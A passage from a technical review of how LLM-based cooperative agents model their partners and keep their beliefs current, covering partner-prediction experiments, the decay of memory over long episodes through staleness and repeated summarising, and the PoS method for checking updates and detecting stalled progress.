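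Much of the time saved came at the end of the episode. Only the simulated human could clean, fill, pour or switch things on and off, and the robot usually finished first. With Gemini, the human did 36.3% of its planning after the robot had finished, and this fell to 20.5% when the agents had both kinds of information. The robot's share of completed subtasks stayed between 52% and 61% in all 32 runs, so the division of work changed little. The human spent less time working alone, which an average over the team would not show.

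#### World knowledge or the partner's state?

The partner's-state condition also gave agents more information about objects. While two agents shared a room, each added to its own record whatever its partner could currently see. The drop in wasted effort could therefore have come from seeing more of the room.

A further test with the two Llama models helps separate these causes. The researchers gave both agents the true position of every object at all times, so neither could learn anything about objects from its partner. Seeing the partner's state still reduced wasted effort, from 60.0% to 54.8% for Llama 8B and from 35.6% to 31.5% for Llama 70B. Extra world knowledge therefore cannot explain the whole benefit, although the longer prompt still might. The success rate stayed at 76.9% for Llama 70B and fell from 64.7% to 62.6% for Llama 8B.

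Complete object knowledge shortened episodes by 43% for both models, but most of the wasted effort remained. Two agents who know that the mug is in the bedroom may still both go to fetch it.

#### When pooled knowledge did harm

Llama 8B did worst when it had pooled object knowledge without the partner's state. Its success rate fell by 6.6 points, about three times the standard error, and its episodes became 17% longer. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect this happened because the pooled entries lacked sources. If the mug's location in a robot's record suddenly changes to the bedroom with no explanation, the robot may not realise that its partner is already dealing with the mug. They suggest tagging each shared entry with its source.

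Their own results give some reason for doubt. Llama 8B achieved its highest success rate (64.7%) when agents had complete object knowledge, even though those agents had no source tags either. But they had a complete list from the start, so fewer entries appeared without explanation. Rerunning the pooled condition with source tags would settle the question.

### Predicting the partner's next action

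Asking agents to predict their partner's next action lowered success in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and available information. The table shows the changes, which average −3.9 percentage points.

| Model | Neither | Object knowledge | Partner's state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.9 | +1.9 | −2.2 | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | −4.8 | −3.7 | −4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −4.4 | −4.1 | −2.1 | −2.5 |
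| DeepSeek V3.2 | −7.1 | −6.6 | −5.2 | −2.4 |

If the pairings were independent and prediction had no effect, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 experiments. The pairings share models and tasks, so they are not fully independent, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance. The one increase, for Llama 8B with pooled knowledge, is smaller than its standard error. Prediction also lowered success in all four tests with complete object knowledge, though the drops for Llama 70B were only 1.6 and 0.6 points.

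Szlatincsán and colleagues think agents relied too much on their guesses about what their partners would do. A robot that expects its partner to fetch the mug may not go for it, and if the partner does something else, nobody fetches it. In line with this, wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 pairings. The agents got in each other's way less but finished fewer tasks.

The prompting setup may also explain the result. Agents had at most 250 tokens for each planning step, with or without prediction. An agent that had to predict therefore had less room to reason about its own action, which could lower success even if every prediction were right. Making the prediction in a separate call would remove this shared limit. The predicting agent's prompt also listed all the actions available to its partner.

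Prediction made agents write about their partners more. They mentioned their partners in 10–53% of planning steps without prediction and 55–100% with it. DeepSeek mentioned its partner at almost every step and had the largest losses, so counting mentions is a poor way to measure partner modelling.

#### Lenient and strict scoring

The researchers also checked whether the predictions were right. The two agents plan at different moments, so when one makes a prediction, the other is usually mid-action. Lenient scoring accepts a prediction that matches either the partner's current action or its next one, while strict scoring accepts only the next one.

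Suppose the partner is carrying the mug to the dining table, and the robot reads in its prompt that the partner is walking through the living room. If the robot predicts "walk to the table", lenient scoring counts this as correct, even though the robot has only recognised what the partner is already doing. To anticipate the next action, the robot would have to predict that the partner will put the mug down, which takes some idea of the partner's goal.

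Strict scoring lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, even when a prediction only had to name the right type of action, such as "walk" or "place". It also halved the apparent benefit of seeing the partner's state. For the robot using Llama 70B, seeing it raised accuracy by 14.4 points under lenient scoring and 7.2 under strict scoring. When both agents knew where every object was, lenient accuracy rose from 57.0% to 65.6%, entirely because of better recognition of current actions, while strict accuracy barely changed, from 43.8% to 43.5%.

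Under strict scoring, the best predictor in the main experiment was right only 35.4% of the time. Some errors were unavoidable, because a partner who has to move both a mug and a tray can sensibly start with either. With DeepSeek, the drop in success shrank from 7.1 to 2.4 points as the robot's lenient accuracy rose from 27.9% to 49.0%, which suggests that better predictions do less harm. But the Llama models did not show this pattern, and DeepSeek's more accurate agents also had more information. Giving some agents correct predictions would be a better test.

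#### What the experiment leaves open

Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The simulator identified every visible object perfectly and carried out the agents' chosen actions, and a language model also played the human. A real robot would sometimes misread what its partner was doing, which might reduce the benefit of seeing the partner.

The experiment tests whether agents can predict their partners' actions, not whether they attribute beliefs to them, because nobody asked the agents what their partners believed. A robot that knows people often go to the kitchen can predict that its partner will walk there, without representing the partner's false belief that the mug is in the kitchen.

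It also doesn't directly contradict positive results from systems that talk, such as CoBel-World. A robot that expects its partner to search the wrong room can tell it where the mug is, while the PARTNR agents could only adjust their own actions. The target of the prediction matters too. Mangalindan and colleagues tested a robot arm that inferred which picture its partner was building from. That picture stayed the same throughout the task, so every move and message added evidence about it, whereas a partner's next action keeps changing.

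### Combining partner beliefs with a logic checker

In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, March 2026), three agents could talk and also kept written beliefs. They delivered food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city, and a district's health fell when it ran short of any of these. Each agent took seven turns, and their score was the average health of the districts at the end.

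The researchers compared four versions of the agents:

- a basic version, which sent messages and acted;
- a version that also wrote down what the other agents would probably do;
- a version that wrote down its own beliefs about the city and had them checked for contradictions;
- a version that did both.

To check the agent's beliefs, the system translated them into logical statements and passed them to Clingo, a program that can detect contradictions. If Clingo found one, the system identified a small set of conflicting statements, and a language model explained the conflict in ordinary words. The agent then had up to three attempts to produce consistent beliefs.

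GPT-4o scored well in every version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest scores but improved when it wrote both kinds of belief. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it wrote only about the other agents, and adding its own checked beliefs lowered its score. Kostka and Chudziak report 95% confidence intervals but no significance tests or exact number of trials. They suggest that the additions overloaded some models but did not measure this.

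The comparison also combines several possible causes, because the version with checked beliefs had more text, feedback from Clingo and extra attempts, any of which could change the score. Clingo can detect that two beliefs conflict but can't verify that a belief is true, so an agent that wrongly believes a district has plenty of food will pass the check if nothing else in its record contradicts that belief. Agents in every version could announce their plans, so predicting those plans may have added little. The strongest models also had little room to improve because they already scored well.

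### Comparison conditions for a fair test

If a partner model does not help, its beliefs may be wrong or the agent may not use them. Supplying the agent with correct beliefs separates these cases. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this test on household tasks. Correct beliefs raised the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 55% to 75%, so that model could use better beliefs. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered every question about the supplied beliefs correctly but completed only 20% of the tasks, so more accurate beliefs alone would not have been enough for it.

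Even if a partner model improves teamwork, the improvement may not depend on the model's contents. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested for something similar in conversations in which pairs of GPT-5 agents described abstract shapes to each other. The agents' wording overlapped heavily, but it overlapped about as much when the researchers matched up turns from two different conversations about the same shape. Human partners' wording overlapped more in real conversations than in these artificial ones. On this evidence, the agents' overlap came from the task and the model rather than from a shared history, although it was close to its maximum, which left little room for a difference.

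A similar swap works for partner models. The agent writes its partner model as usual, and a program replaces it with one of similar length from an episode involving other objects. The agent has then done the same extra reasoning and the prompt is about as long, but it has no useful information about this partner. The replacement involves other objects because a record that placed the mug in the wrong room could mislead the agent and make its performance worse.

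The tasks should also include cases where modelling the partner's beliefs leads to a different action. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) uses a game with this property, in which an agent that knows which of two boxes holds a reward competes with one that doesn't. An informed agent that ignores its rival's beliefs will walk to the reward and give the location away, while one that considers them should lead the rival to the empty box. Instructions to reason about the rival's beliefs produced no reliable change in the behaviour of 11 small vision-language models. A system with a hand-designed component for such beliefs succeeded, but it also differed from those models in other ways.

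In a household test, the robot could move a mug while its partner is out and then see the partner walk towards the old location. An agent that tracks only objects and visible actions has no reason to speak up, while one that tracks beliefs does. The test should therefore allow messages. A fair test needs at least these six conditions:

| Condition | What the agent receives | What the comparison shows |
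|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Its own percepts and record | Starting point |
| 2. World facts | Condition 1, plus what its partner knows about objects, with sources | Against 1: the value of knowing more about the world |
| 3. Partner's state | Condition 2, plus what its partner is visibly doing | Against 2: the value of seeing the partner act |
| 4. Swapped partner model | Condition 3, plus a partner model from an unrelated episode | Against 3: the effect of a longer prompt and extra reasoning |
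| 5. Own partner model | Condition 3, plus the agent's account of its partner's beliefs and plans | Against 4: the value of modelling this partner |
| 6. Correct partner model | Condition 3, plus a true account from the simulator | Against 5: the cost of errors in the agent's own account |

The agents in all six conditions should use the same language model and have the same limits on tokens and planning steps. They should also replan equally often, or the researchers should test replanning separately, as Goel and colleagues did in Overcooked.

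Researchers need more tasks to detect a smaller benefit. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 80% to 85%, each condition needs about 900 independent tasks. Giving every condition the same tasks and comparing the results task by task can reduce that number. Repeating the runs shows how much the results vary by chance.

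## How beliefs go out of date over long episodes

The mug task takes a few minutes, but a robot that works in the house all day acts on entries it wrote hundreds of steps earlier. Some of them will be stale beliefs, which were true when the robot recorded them but have since become false. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of agent memory, *From Storage to Experience*, that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign because it still seems relevant. For example, a search of the robot's record for "mug" matches this morning's entry as well as one from a minute ago.

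A record can go wrong over time in at least five ways:

| Kind of decay | In the mug example |
|---|---|
| Unseen change | The partner carries the mug to the bedroom while the robot is in the living room. |
| Missed update | The robot's camera picks up the mug on the nightstand, but its record still places the mug in the kitchen. |
| Lost detail | "Mug probably on the kitchen counter, last seen at step 12" becomes "mug in kitchen" after several rewrites. |
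| Stored guess | The robot hears a clink, guesses that the partner is washing the mug, and records "mug in sink" as a fact. |
| Outdated partner model | The partner wanted the mug for tea but has since poured a glass of water. The robot still records that they want the mug. |

A stored guess gets harder to correct over time, because a hundred steps later nothing in the entry shows that it was originally a guess. It is not strictly a stale belief, since it may never have been true.

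### Deciding when to look again

The robot can estimate how likely an unseen change is, though it cannot tell by reasoning alone whether one has happened. If the partner has a 2% chance of moving the mug at each step and never brings it back, the probability that the mug is still where the robot saw it 50 steps ago is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The mug stays put for 50 steps on average, but it has probably moved by then because a few long stays raise the average.

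Whether 36% is too low depends on the cost of a mistake. If the robot last saw the mug n steps ago, a trip to the wrong room wastes W steps and checking first takes C steps, it should check when:

(1 − 0.98^n) × W > C

If a wasted trip takes 10 steps and a look through the kitchen door takes 2, the robot should look when the chance that the mug has moved exceeds 20%, which happens after 12 steps. For a sofa with a 0.01% chance of moving at each step, it takes about 2,200 steps to reach the same threshold. The rule applies only when the robot is about to use the belief.

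One look may not be enough to tell whether an object is still where the robot last saw it. *PreSIST* (2026), which predicts how long objects stay in place, builds on a filter that allows for missed detections and false alarms. Suppose the camera misses the mug 20% of the time when it is there and mistakes a jar for it 5% of the time when it is not. After 50 steps, seeing the mug raises the probability that it is there from 36% to about 90%, and not seeing it lowers the probability to about 11%. After a sighting, the robot should therefore start its next calculation from 90%, not 100%.

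The robot also needs a way to estimate the 2% rate. For a new object, the method in *Which Objects Stay?* (2026) finds the training objects closest to it in appearance and shape, and estimates from their histories how long such things stay put. It then adjusts the estimate for the individual object each time the robot finds it in place or moved, and keeps that estimate when the object changes location. A mug in daily use would soon get a higher rate of movement than the vase beside it. However, the starting estimate assumes a constant risk of movement, while the actual risk can vary with the time of day, since people tend to clear the table after meals.

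*Lifelong small-object navigation in changing object layouts* (2026) introduces a test in which objects are moved between episodes, while the agent is not watching. In its main example, the agent goes to where it remembers a newspaper, finds it missing, updates its memory and searches elsewhere. An agent that also estimated how long newspapers stay put might have skipped the first trip.

### Missing a change that is in view

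An agent can keep a stale belief even after receiving evidence against it. Belief inertia is one cause. Another is that the evidence may not mention the old belief, which *STALE* (2026) calls implicit conflict. If the partner says "I'm having my tea in bed", the robot has to infer that the mug has left the kitchen. The STALE benchmark contains 400 everyday scenarios of this kind and tests whether the agent recognises that the old belief is outdated, rejects questions that assume it ("Which kitchen shelf is the mug on?"), and acts on the new situation without being told to.

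*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) includes a similar test for embodied agents. The agent's history shows a book moving from a bed to a box and then to a desk, along with distracting events. An agent that returns to the bed for the book has failed to update its record, even though it saw every move.

In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) measured how much harm a missed update can do. Their agents had to cross a grid of ice without stepping into a hole. Each agent had a memory that labelled all 64 squares as safe or dangerous, and in one condition about 14% of the labels had become false. The agents could also read a complete, current description of the grid. GPT-4o fell into a hole in 74.4% of runs with the outdated memory and 28.0% with no memory. With the outdated memory, its fatal runs lasted 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 for successful ones, which suggests it was following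 remembered routes directly.

The harm varied by model. In the same condition, the old memory raised the death rate from 30.0% to 49.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 1.6% to 21.6% for GLM-5.1 and from 8.0% to 12.0% for Qwen3.6-Plus. The experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from memory, because the current description already contained everything the agents needed. A household robot sees one room at a time and would lose much more by discarding its memory.

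A robot with a camera may also be worse at noticing when its surroundings contradict its stored beliefs. Sun and Zhang asked models which entries the current grid contradicted. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding stale entries without flagging good ones. GLM-5.1 averaged about 0.90 when it read the grid as text and 0.067 when it saw the same grid as an image. The images were readable, since Qwen scored 0.887 on them.

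An agent that acts on a stale memory is at fault only if it had better information. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) separates tasks in which the agent has only its memory from tasks in which it remembers that a meeting is in Room A but an authoritative calendar lists Room B. A robot that drives to the kitchen for a mug that has since been moved is at fault if its partner has just told it about the move, but not if it hasn't heard.

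### State drift

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, studied what they call state drift, in which an agent acts on a stale or incomplete version of a fact even though the current version is in its prompt. For example, a robot's state has drifted if its prompt contains both "mug in kitchen, step 12" and "partner moved mug to bedroom, step 58", and it drives to the kitchen for the mug. It would be a retrieval failure instead if the second entry had never reached the prompt.

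To separate drift from other errors, they had a language model judge each failed answer with a series of questions, stopping at the first "yes":

1. Was the necessary fact missing from the prompt? This is a retrieval failure.
2. Was the reference answer itself unclear or wrong? This is a fault in the test.
3. Did the answer miss what the question was about? This is a comprehension failure.
4. Was the answer right but in the wrong format? This is a formatting failure.
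5. Should the agent have said that it did not know? This is a failure to abstain.
6. Did the agent state the current value and then draw the wrong conclusion? This is a reasoning failure.

A remaining failure counted as drift only if the answer matched an outdated or incomplete version of a fact in the prompt. The researchers dropped cases that fit no category. In a second pass, they tried to move each drift case into another category and succeeded for 32% to 47%, depending on the benchmark.

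| Benchmark | Failures examined | Share due to drift |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval (questions about long chat histories) | 36 | 44.4% |
| MemoryArena, shopping | 200 | 63.5% |
| MemoryArena, search | 200 | 38.5% |
| MemoryArena, travel | 200 | 19.0% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 16 | 62.5% |

These are shares of failures, not of all answers. On LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had all the necessary evidence in its prompt and answered 270 of 306 questions correctly. Drift accounted for 16 of the 36 errors, or about 5% of all questions. The 95% confidence intervals are wide for the two smallest samples, at 30% to 60% for LongMemEval and 39% to 82% for τ²-bench.

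To test whether weak reasoning was the underlying cause, Fan and colleagues switched on the model's step-by-step reasoning for 50 LongMemEval questions. Accuracy fell from 84% to 76%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from reasoning.

State drift as they measured it includes more than acting on an old version of a fact. In their worked example, a user mentions three fish tanks: a named 20-gallon tank discussed at length, a 5-gallon tank, and a 1-gallon tank set up for a friend's child and mentioned only once. When asked how many tanks there are, including the child's, the model answers two. It left out a tank even though no fact had changed. Drift was also more common among failed questions that drew on several conversations (10 of 14) than among those about an updated fact (2 of 8), although these samples are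 small (p ≈ 0.07). The 44.4% therefore includes both omissions and stale beliefs, and nobody has established how many of each.

#### How far the judges agreed

On LongMemEval, a failure counted as drift only if judges from two model families both labeled it drift. Those judges agreed on 69% of cases, with a kappa of 0.37 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For two passes by the same judge, the paper reports 78% agreement and a kappa of 0.67. But kappa can be at most about 0.58 when two passes agree on 78% of yes-or-no decisions, so one of the figures must be wrong or refer to something else.

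Two people also labelled 12 cases, half of which the model judges had disagreed on. One person found drift in one case and the other found it in three, while the model judge had found it in six, so Fan and colleagues treat their rates as upper limits. When the judges had to explain why the wrong version had won, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

#### Which memory designs helped

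Because of that disagreement, the researchers wrote their own benchmark, StateMemBench, in which they control how each fact changes. Its 322 questions are about long conversations, and the scoring distinguishes outdated answers from other wrong answers. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| What the model worked from | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | 14.9% |
| A-Mem, the best existing memory system tested | 19.9% |
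| Passages retrieved by similarity of meaning | 20.5% |
| StateMem, facts extracted only | 17.4% |
| StateMem, superseded facts also marked | 29.8% |
| StateMem, complete | 36.3% |

The paper's own system, StateMem, stores each fact separately and withholds a fact from the model once a later one replaces it. Marking replaced facts brought the largest gain. The complete system also tells the model to recompute values that depend on a changed fact, which added about six points. It also records which facts depend on which, but removing those links raised the score slightly, to 37.3%.

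A weaker model benefited less. With Qwen-3.5-9B, marking replaced facts raised the score only from 15.5% to 17.1%. The complete system reached 23.3%, about the same as the 22.4% for GraphRAG, an existing system that stores facts as a graph.

A single prompt did better than StateMem on the 60 scenarios where the researchers compared them. The prompt has the model list each relevant fact's values in order, with turn numbers, and use the latest. Adding this prompt to six memory and retrieval systems raised their scores by 32 to 67 points. An equally long prompt without those instructions produced part of that gain, and listing the values added another 15 to 32 points. The method works only if the whole conversation fits in the prompt.

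Fan and colleagues designed both methods around the failures in their benchmark, so the gains would probably be smaller on other tasks. On LongMemEval with DeepSeek, the list of values did about as well as the equally long prompt. For a household robot, the easiest lesson to apply is to mark "mug in kitchen" as superseded at step 58, keep it for inspection, and show the model only the current entry.

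### Drift through repeated summarising

A robot that cannot keep its full history in the prompt has to summarize it, and usually writes each new summary from the previous one. This can gradually distort the information, a problem that Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) call semantic drift in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. In their example, a user says they like mildly spicy food. One rewrite changes this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent then recommends ghost pepper wings.

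The proposed SSGM framework keeps two records, a working memory that the agent can rewrite and a permanent log of raw observations. After every N rewrites, the system corrects the working memory against the log. If each rewrite adds at most ε of error, T rewrites can add up to T × ε without corrections but only about N × ε with them. With an ε of 0.002, 200 rewrites could produce an error of up to 0.4. Correcting after every 10 rewrites would limit it to about 0.02, plus any error the correction leaves behind.

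Lam and colleagues argue for all of this without measuring any of it. They made up the spicy-food example and only sketch the proof, which assumes that correction reliably removes most of the error, the hardest part to achieve. They predict that drift will level off with corrections and grow roughly in a straight line without them, and they suggest tests of this that they have not run.

The framework could also miss a change in an object's location. It measures drift by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and "the mug is in the kitchen" may have nearly the same embedding as "the mug is in the bedroom". It also rejects any update that contradicts a set of protected facts, so if the mug's location were protected, the robot could never record that the mug had moved. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this risk, giving the example of a user who changes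 address.

#### What others have measured

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tracked how memories of conversations changed as models repeatedly rewrote them. They counted timing errors and errors that turned a plan or possibility into a fact, or the reverse.

| Error | Model | At first writing | By round four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong timing | Gemma | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Wrong timing | Qwen | 7.0% | 91.1% |
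| Plan, possibility or fact confused | Gemma | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Plan, possibility or fact confused | Qwen | 12.0% | 92.6% |

In the mug example, "the partner may take the mug to the bedroom" would become "the partner took the mug to the bedroom". Liu and Zhao caution that the settings and the set of memories also differed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

A summary can also lose a fact because of its position in the text. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one line about a user's favourite skincare brand. The line was 40% of the way through the summary in session 8 and 93% of the way through by session 30. The next five summaries all exceeded their length limit, so the program cut off their ends, and the line disappeared. A belief graph with one entry per object avoids this loss, as long as the program deletes entries by relevance or age rather than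 position.

Keeping the original observations seems to help an agent retain facts. In a small experiment in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a model read a document containing twelve facts and periodically summarized what it had read. It recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts when each summary replaced the last, and about 95% when it could search an archive of the original text. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the gap may be smaller for a stronger one.

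But stronger models can have this problem too. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that rewritten memories helped agents at first but then became less useful, and that agents sometimes performed worse than with no memory. After building memories from correct solutions, GPT-5.4 failed 54% of a set of abstract puzzles that it had previously solved without memory. Agents that kept their original episodes without rewriting them stayed competitive. These results support SSGM's permanent log, though they do not test its schedule of corrections.

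### Guesses stored as facts

The first version of a memory can already be wrong. Liu and Zhao checked 400 memories that models had written from two collections of conversations, and found that 17% to 21% lacked support even after a wider search of the history. In one case, a woman hoped to found a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. The stored memory was that she was building the academy with their support. Checking memories before storing them did not solve the problem, because the checking models accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones.

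Source notes were often incomplete, which limited how much they helped. The passages the writing model cited were insufficient to support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51% in the other. The wider search found the missing support in about 60% of those cases. If the robot infers from three separate mornings that its partner uses the mug for tea, its entry should list all three mornings, or a later check may wrongly delete the entry.

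An error is much easier to undo if the entry includes the evidence behind it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) concludes that whether an agent can recover from a wrong memory depends on what was stored, not on how capable the model is. If a robot has stored "mug in sink; guessed from a clink at step 30", it can drop the belief when it learns that the clink came from its partner washing a glass. If it stored only "mug in sink", it may keep searching the sink, which is a form of belief trapping. It may also pass the guess to another agent and later take that agent's repetition of it as confirmation.

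### Memory across episodes in MindForge

MindForge agents carry three kinds of memory from one Minecraft task to the next:

- **Episodic memory** holds failed attempts, each with the situation, the program the agent ran and the criticism it received. Before acting, the agent retrieves the five most relevant failures and a language model summarises them. This memory also holds details about partners from past conversations.
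- **Semantic memory** holds general beliefs about the world and how to do tasks.
- **Procedural memory** holds programs that worked, so that the agent can reuse them.

The corrected belief about punching trees with bare hands is in semantic memory, so the agent can use it in every later attempt. It is unlikely to go out of date, because the rules of Minecraft do not change during play. But bad advice could replace a correct answer just as easily, and the printed entry contains no earlier version to restore.

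Only some models kept a benefit after their conversations ended. When Lică and colleagues then had agents collect dirt alone, Llama 3.1-8B's success rate rose from 12.5% to 25% and Mixtral's rose by a similar margin, but Mistral-7B's stayed at 37.5%. Across all three models and both the dirt and wood tasks, successes rose from about 41 of 144 trials to 53, which could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17).

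The test of episodic memory is even less conclusive. Without episodic memory, Mixtral succeeded in one fewer of 24 trials on each task, falling from 29% to 25% on dirt and from 50% to 46% on wood. Llama 3.1-8B succeeded in one more trial on dirt, rising from 12.5% to 16.7%. Lică and colleagues conclude that remembering failures improves performance, but differences of one trial do not show this for any model. They expected the benefit to grow in longer tasks but did not test this.

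A weak model might do better without these memories, plausibly because the model that failed also summarises why it failed. If the summary gives a missing shovel as the cause when the fault was in the model's code, the next attempt starts from a false belief.

#### When the partner changes their mind

MindForge updates its partner models through conversation, so if a partner learns something or changes their plans between conversations, the stored model does not change. In the mug example, the robot could keep fetching the mug every morning for someone who has given up tea.

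A belief about what a partner wants can go out of date, just as a belief about an object's location can. If there is a 1% chance at each step that the partner stops wanting a mug they requested, there is about a 61% chance that they still want it after 50 steps. Suppose an unwanted delivery wastes 12 steps and asking "Do you still want the mug?" takes 2. The robot should ask once the request is 19 steps old, because the expected waste from delivering without asking then exceeds 2 steps. If the robot sees its partner pour a glass of water, it has a reason to ask sooner, since the partner may no longer want the mug.

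## Detecting and repairing wrong beliefs during an episode

After hearing a clink, the robot records "mug in sink". It looks in the sink, then on the draining board, then in the sink again. Each action makes sense if the record is right, so the robot can keep searching until it runs out of time. It needs a way to detect, during the task, that its record is wrong or that it is not making progress.

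PoS (Progression of States) checks each change to its record before accepting it and measures whether recent changes have brought the agent closer to its goal. *Beyond Memory* introduced the term "belief trapping" for an agent that keeps acting without such progress.

### What PoS records

The record has four parts: an estimate of the world, the goal, the epistemic gaps and the achievement gaps. The estimate consists of entities, their states and the relations between them. Every state and relation has a source and a confidence, and the supporting evidence if there is any. For the robot at the sink, it might read:

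- entities: robot, mug, sink, dining table;
- state: the sink is empty; source: camera, step 34; confidence: 95%;
- relation: mug in sink; source: guess from a sound, step 30; confidence: 60%;
- achievement gap: the mug is not on the dining table.

PoS leaves out anything that could not affect which actions are possible, how to judge their results or whether the goal is met.

A robot setting a table may have several gaps open at once, such as a missing mug, plate and fork. If it switches between them at every step, it may close none of them. PoS therefore selects the gap it ranks as most valuable to close and keeps it active until it is resolved. The rest of the record remains available, so the robot can still notice the plate while it looks for the mug.

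### Checking an update before accepting it

Each step of the task goes through the same sequence:

1. The agent acts, receives an observation and writes a candidate update to its record.
2. A separate prompt, the Belief Sentinel, examines the new and changed entries. It looks for entries that contradict each other, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for entries that contradict the observations, such as a mug in a sink that the camera shows to be empty.
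3. The agent compares the Sentinel's objections with the evidence, revises the update and stores it.

The Sentinel also runs a wider audit every eight steps, or every 32 in one test. Estimate-Verify-Update has the model compare expectation and observation before it writes a belief, whereas PoS examines beliefs the model has already written.

The agent makes the final decision, so it can dismiss a correct objection. The check also tests only whether the record is consistent with the evidence, so a false belief such as "mug in sink" passes until the robot looks in the sink.

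### When the checker shares the agent's mistake

In the PoS experiments, the same language model acted as agent and Sentinel, with separate prompts but the same observations. If the robot's vision software labels a jar on the dining table as a mug, the agent will record that the mug is on the table, and the Sentinel will find that this matches the observation. A logic program like the one Kostka and Chudziak used would also accept the entry, because nothing contradicts it.

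*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models catch their own visual mistakes. Six vision-language models answered questions about medical images, then judged the answers in fresh prompts. On average, they accepted 71% of the wrong answers. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. False acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images, so medical images are an unusually hard case.

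Having the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer helped little, because 79% of the time it repeated the error or made a compatible one. It worked better to have the model identify the smallest visible difference between its answer and an alternative, then check for that difference in a fresh prompt that included neither answer. For the jar, the question might be "Does this object have a handle?" This test caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers but also rejected 12% of the correct ones.

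Agents that can run tests get better evidence than a second opinion provides, but they still miss many errors. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that worked by typing commands. The agents checked almost every solution, detected 61% of the wrong ones and repaired 49% of those they detected. Checks that reported an error were right 93% of the time, but when a check reported no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. If the same holds for a belief record, an objection from the Sentinel is strong evidence of a mistake, but no objection is only weak evidence that the record is correct.

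A useful check therefore brings in information the agent did not have. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), models that reviewed finished software barely beat chance. Telling the programming agent once which tests had failed achieved about as much as three rounds of insisting that something was wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording what a check examined separately from the confidence in its result. Such a record would distinguish "matches the camera's label" from "someone has confirmed that this is a mug".

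### Measuring whether the agent is stuck

One step without progress means little, so PoS considers the last eight updates together. It calculates three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- **Gap persistence (P)** is the share of gaps open at the start of the window that stay open throughout. PoS calculates it separately for epistemic and achievement gaps, and sets it to 0 if there were none of that type.
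- **Stagnation (S)** is the share of updates that brought no progress. In tasks that involve changing the world, the Sentinel judges whether an update helped. In diagnostic tasks, a formula counts an update as progress if it changed the agent's confidence in its conclusions by more than a set amount.
- **Recurrence (R)** measures repetition. PoS compares the part of the record that concerns the active gap with its versions one, two, three and four steps earlier, and takes the highest rate of near-matches.

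The health score combines them:

H = 1 − max over gap types of [P × max(S, R)]

Suppose the robot has to bring four things to the table and looks back over ten updates. It has delivered the plate in that time, so three of the four gaps have stayed open and P is 0.75. Eight of the ten updates brought no progress, so S is 0.8. Half of the comparisons at the best-matching interval showed repetition, so R is 0.5. The robot believes it knows where everything is, so it has no epistemic gaps. Its score is:

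H = 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4

PoS starts recovery when H is 0.25 or lower, so it does nothing yet. If the robot stays as unproductive until the plate's delivery drops out of the window, the window will begin with only three open gaps, and none of them will have closed. P then rises to 1, H falls to 0.2, and recovery begins.

Taking the larger of S and R means that either one can trigger an alarm. S is high when a robot tries eight different useless actions without repeating any, and R is high when it shuttles between two rooms, even if it records each arrival as progress. Multiplying by P prevents an alarm when the robot is closing its gaps. An unfinished task alone does not trigger one either, because H stays at 1 if S and R are both zero.

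The formula has some drawbacks. H can't fall to 0.25 unless P is at least 0.75, so if a robot closes two of four gaps and then gets stuck, H can't fall that low until those successes leave the window. A robot on a long drive could set off a false alarm if its record of the active gap hardly changes on the way. The score also measures progress according to the robot's record, so if the robot mistakes the jar for the mug, the recorded gap closes and H goes up.

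Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) defined the problem earlier, in terms of accuracy, in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*. They scored a belief by −log b(s*), where b(s*) is the probability the agent gives to the true state. If the mug is in the bedroom, a robot that gives the bedroom 77% scores 0.26, and one that gives it 5% scores 3.0. A belief trap is a set of beliefs from which the agent can no longer expect this score to fall. Zou and colleagues prove that agents can enter such traps if their updating errors grow as their beliefs get further from the truth.

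A working agent can't calculate this score because it doesn't know the true state. Zou and colleagues therefore used visible signs of stalling, such as repeated questions, to decide when to end training runs early. This kept the useless steps after a stall from distorting what the model learned from earlier steps, and raised performance by up to 30 points. But a robot that stalls while its partner is waiting for a mug has to recover rather than end the task.

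### Three ways of being stuck

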